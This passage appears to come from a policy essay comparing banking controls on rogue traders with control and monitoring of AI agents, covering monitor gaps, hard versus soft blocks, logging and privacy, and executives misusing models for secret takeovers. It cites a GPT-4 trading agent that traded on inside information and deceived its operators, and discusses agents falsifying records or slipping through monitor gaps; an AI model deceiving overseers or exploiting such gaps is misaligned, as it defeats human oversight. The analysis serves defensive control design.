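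But even an atypical case can show how a false record gets past a check. If a daily comparison ignores trades with future clearing dates, anyone who enters a future date can avoid it, at Macquarie or anywhere else. An AI company can look for the same gap in its own software, for example by checking which runs its monitor skips and whether an engineer can put a run into that group. The inquiries are much less useful for estimating how often people exploit such gaps or for deciding which gap a company should spend money on first.

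The frequency of misconduct could be very different for AI. In *Artificial Insider*, a paper on insider trading, the law student Manabat argues that conscience, social pressure and the threat of prison restrain people but not AI systems. One of Manabat's examples is a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trading agent under pressure, traded on inside information and then deceived its operators. The threat of prison did not deter Kerviel or Adoboli either, and a company can still discipline the person who runs an agent. But Manabat is right that a company cannot assume agents will be as restrained as most of its staff.

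Scale makes this difference more important. If one trader in 10,000 is willing to falsify records, a bank with 500 traders has about a 5% chance of employing one. If a model falsifies records in one run in 10,000, a company with a million runs a week will have about 100 cases a week. That is a much worse problem, but it is easier to study. A bank might wait ten years for its next rogue trader, while the company could have some idea within a week whether a new control helped.

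### Speed, privacy and the cost of control

Daily checks were an improvement for banks that had been checking monthly, but an agent that takes one action every five seconds takes 17,280 actions a day and could do a lot of damage between checks. More of the controls therefore have to work before an action takes effect.

The FMSB draft distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A hard block prevents an action, though in some cases a more senior person can release it. A soft block is a warning that the person who started the action can dismiss. The draft recommends considering hard blocks where an action is clearly unauthorised or its consequences would be serious, and soft blocks where someone has to use judgement. It does not count a soft block as a control, even if the trader has to tell someone in their own business unit. By that standard, a permission prompt that an engineer can approve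 for their own agent is not a control. A hard block should stop an agent approved only for offline work from reaching the internet.

Reviewing false alarms takes up much more of a company's resources than running automatic blocks or storing logs. Logging everything also creates a privacy problem, because people tell AI models things they would not want an employer to read. An employee might ask about a medical diagnosis or draft a complaint about her manager. A researcher might stop trying strange ideas if every failed attempt stays on file. Some staff would switch to personal accounts, leaving the company with fewer records than before.

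Banks raised similar objections. One respondent told CEBS that labour law made it problematic to require "close monitoring" of staff who moved between the front, middle and back offices. CEBS clarified that the guidelines concerned the change of position itself. An AI company can also be precise about what it monitors. It could keep transcripts for two years if the agent can change code or use the network, and delete ordinary chats after 90 days. An automatic reader could report that a run had used an unapproved tool and withhold the rest of the conversation.

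The company could also give staff a separate chat tool with very little logging for private questions. Someone asking about a diagnosis does not need an agent that can alter the company's servers. An executive could still use this tool to plan a secret takeover, so it should run only publicly available models, which would add little to what the executive could already use at home. Some researchers will still dislike having their experiments recorded, and the company will have to accept that for work with its most capable models.

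### When leaders misuse the model

Rogue traders hid their bets from the bank, and bank leaders had good reasons to want to find those bets. The controls work much less well if leaders do not want to know about misconduct. In 2012, JPMorgan's managers received reports of the breaches and let the trading continue for months. At an AI company, a chief executive who misuses a model may also be able to change the rules, switch off the logs or dismiss the person who asks about them.

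The FMSB draft makes the heads of trading businesses ultimately accountable for controls on unauthorised trading. This makes sense when the suspect is a trader, because the head of business has the authority to stop them. It offers little protection when the head of business is involved, although the draft also says staff should be able to report concerns outside their chain of command.

Capable agents make this problem worse because a leader needs fewer people to carry out a secret project. If a project needs 50 employees and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If agents do most of the work and only two employees know about the project, the chance falls to 4%. Agents may also do work that an employee would refuse or report, and such employees have often been the last obstacle to misconduct by their superiors.

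The request might also sound reasonable. A chief executive could ask for a private copy of the newest model, outside normal monitoring, to discuss confidential legal matters. The security team should not read legal advice, but the company could keep the content private and still record who used the copy, when, for how many hours and with which tools. It could send that record to someone the chief executive cannot dismiss.

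That person could be a director, but a founder with a majority of the votes may be able to replace the board. At least one copy of the figures should therefore go to an outside auditor or regulator, and a contract or law should require the company to tell that recipient before it stops sending them. The auditor or regulator would notice if a private copy of the model meant for legal advice ran agents for 4,000 hours in a month, but not if an executive asked it only fifty questions.

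The banking inquiries help little with this problem, partly because some of the banks chose their own investigators. An AI company can at least test its own arrangement. With the board's approval, an auditor could ask the infrastructure team, in the chief executive's name, for a private copy of the model with no logs, and see whether anyone refuses.
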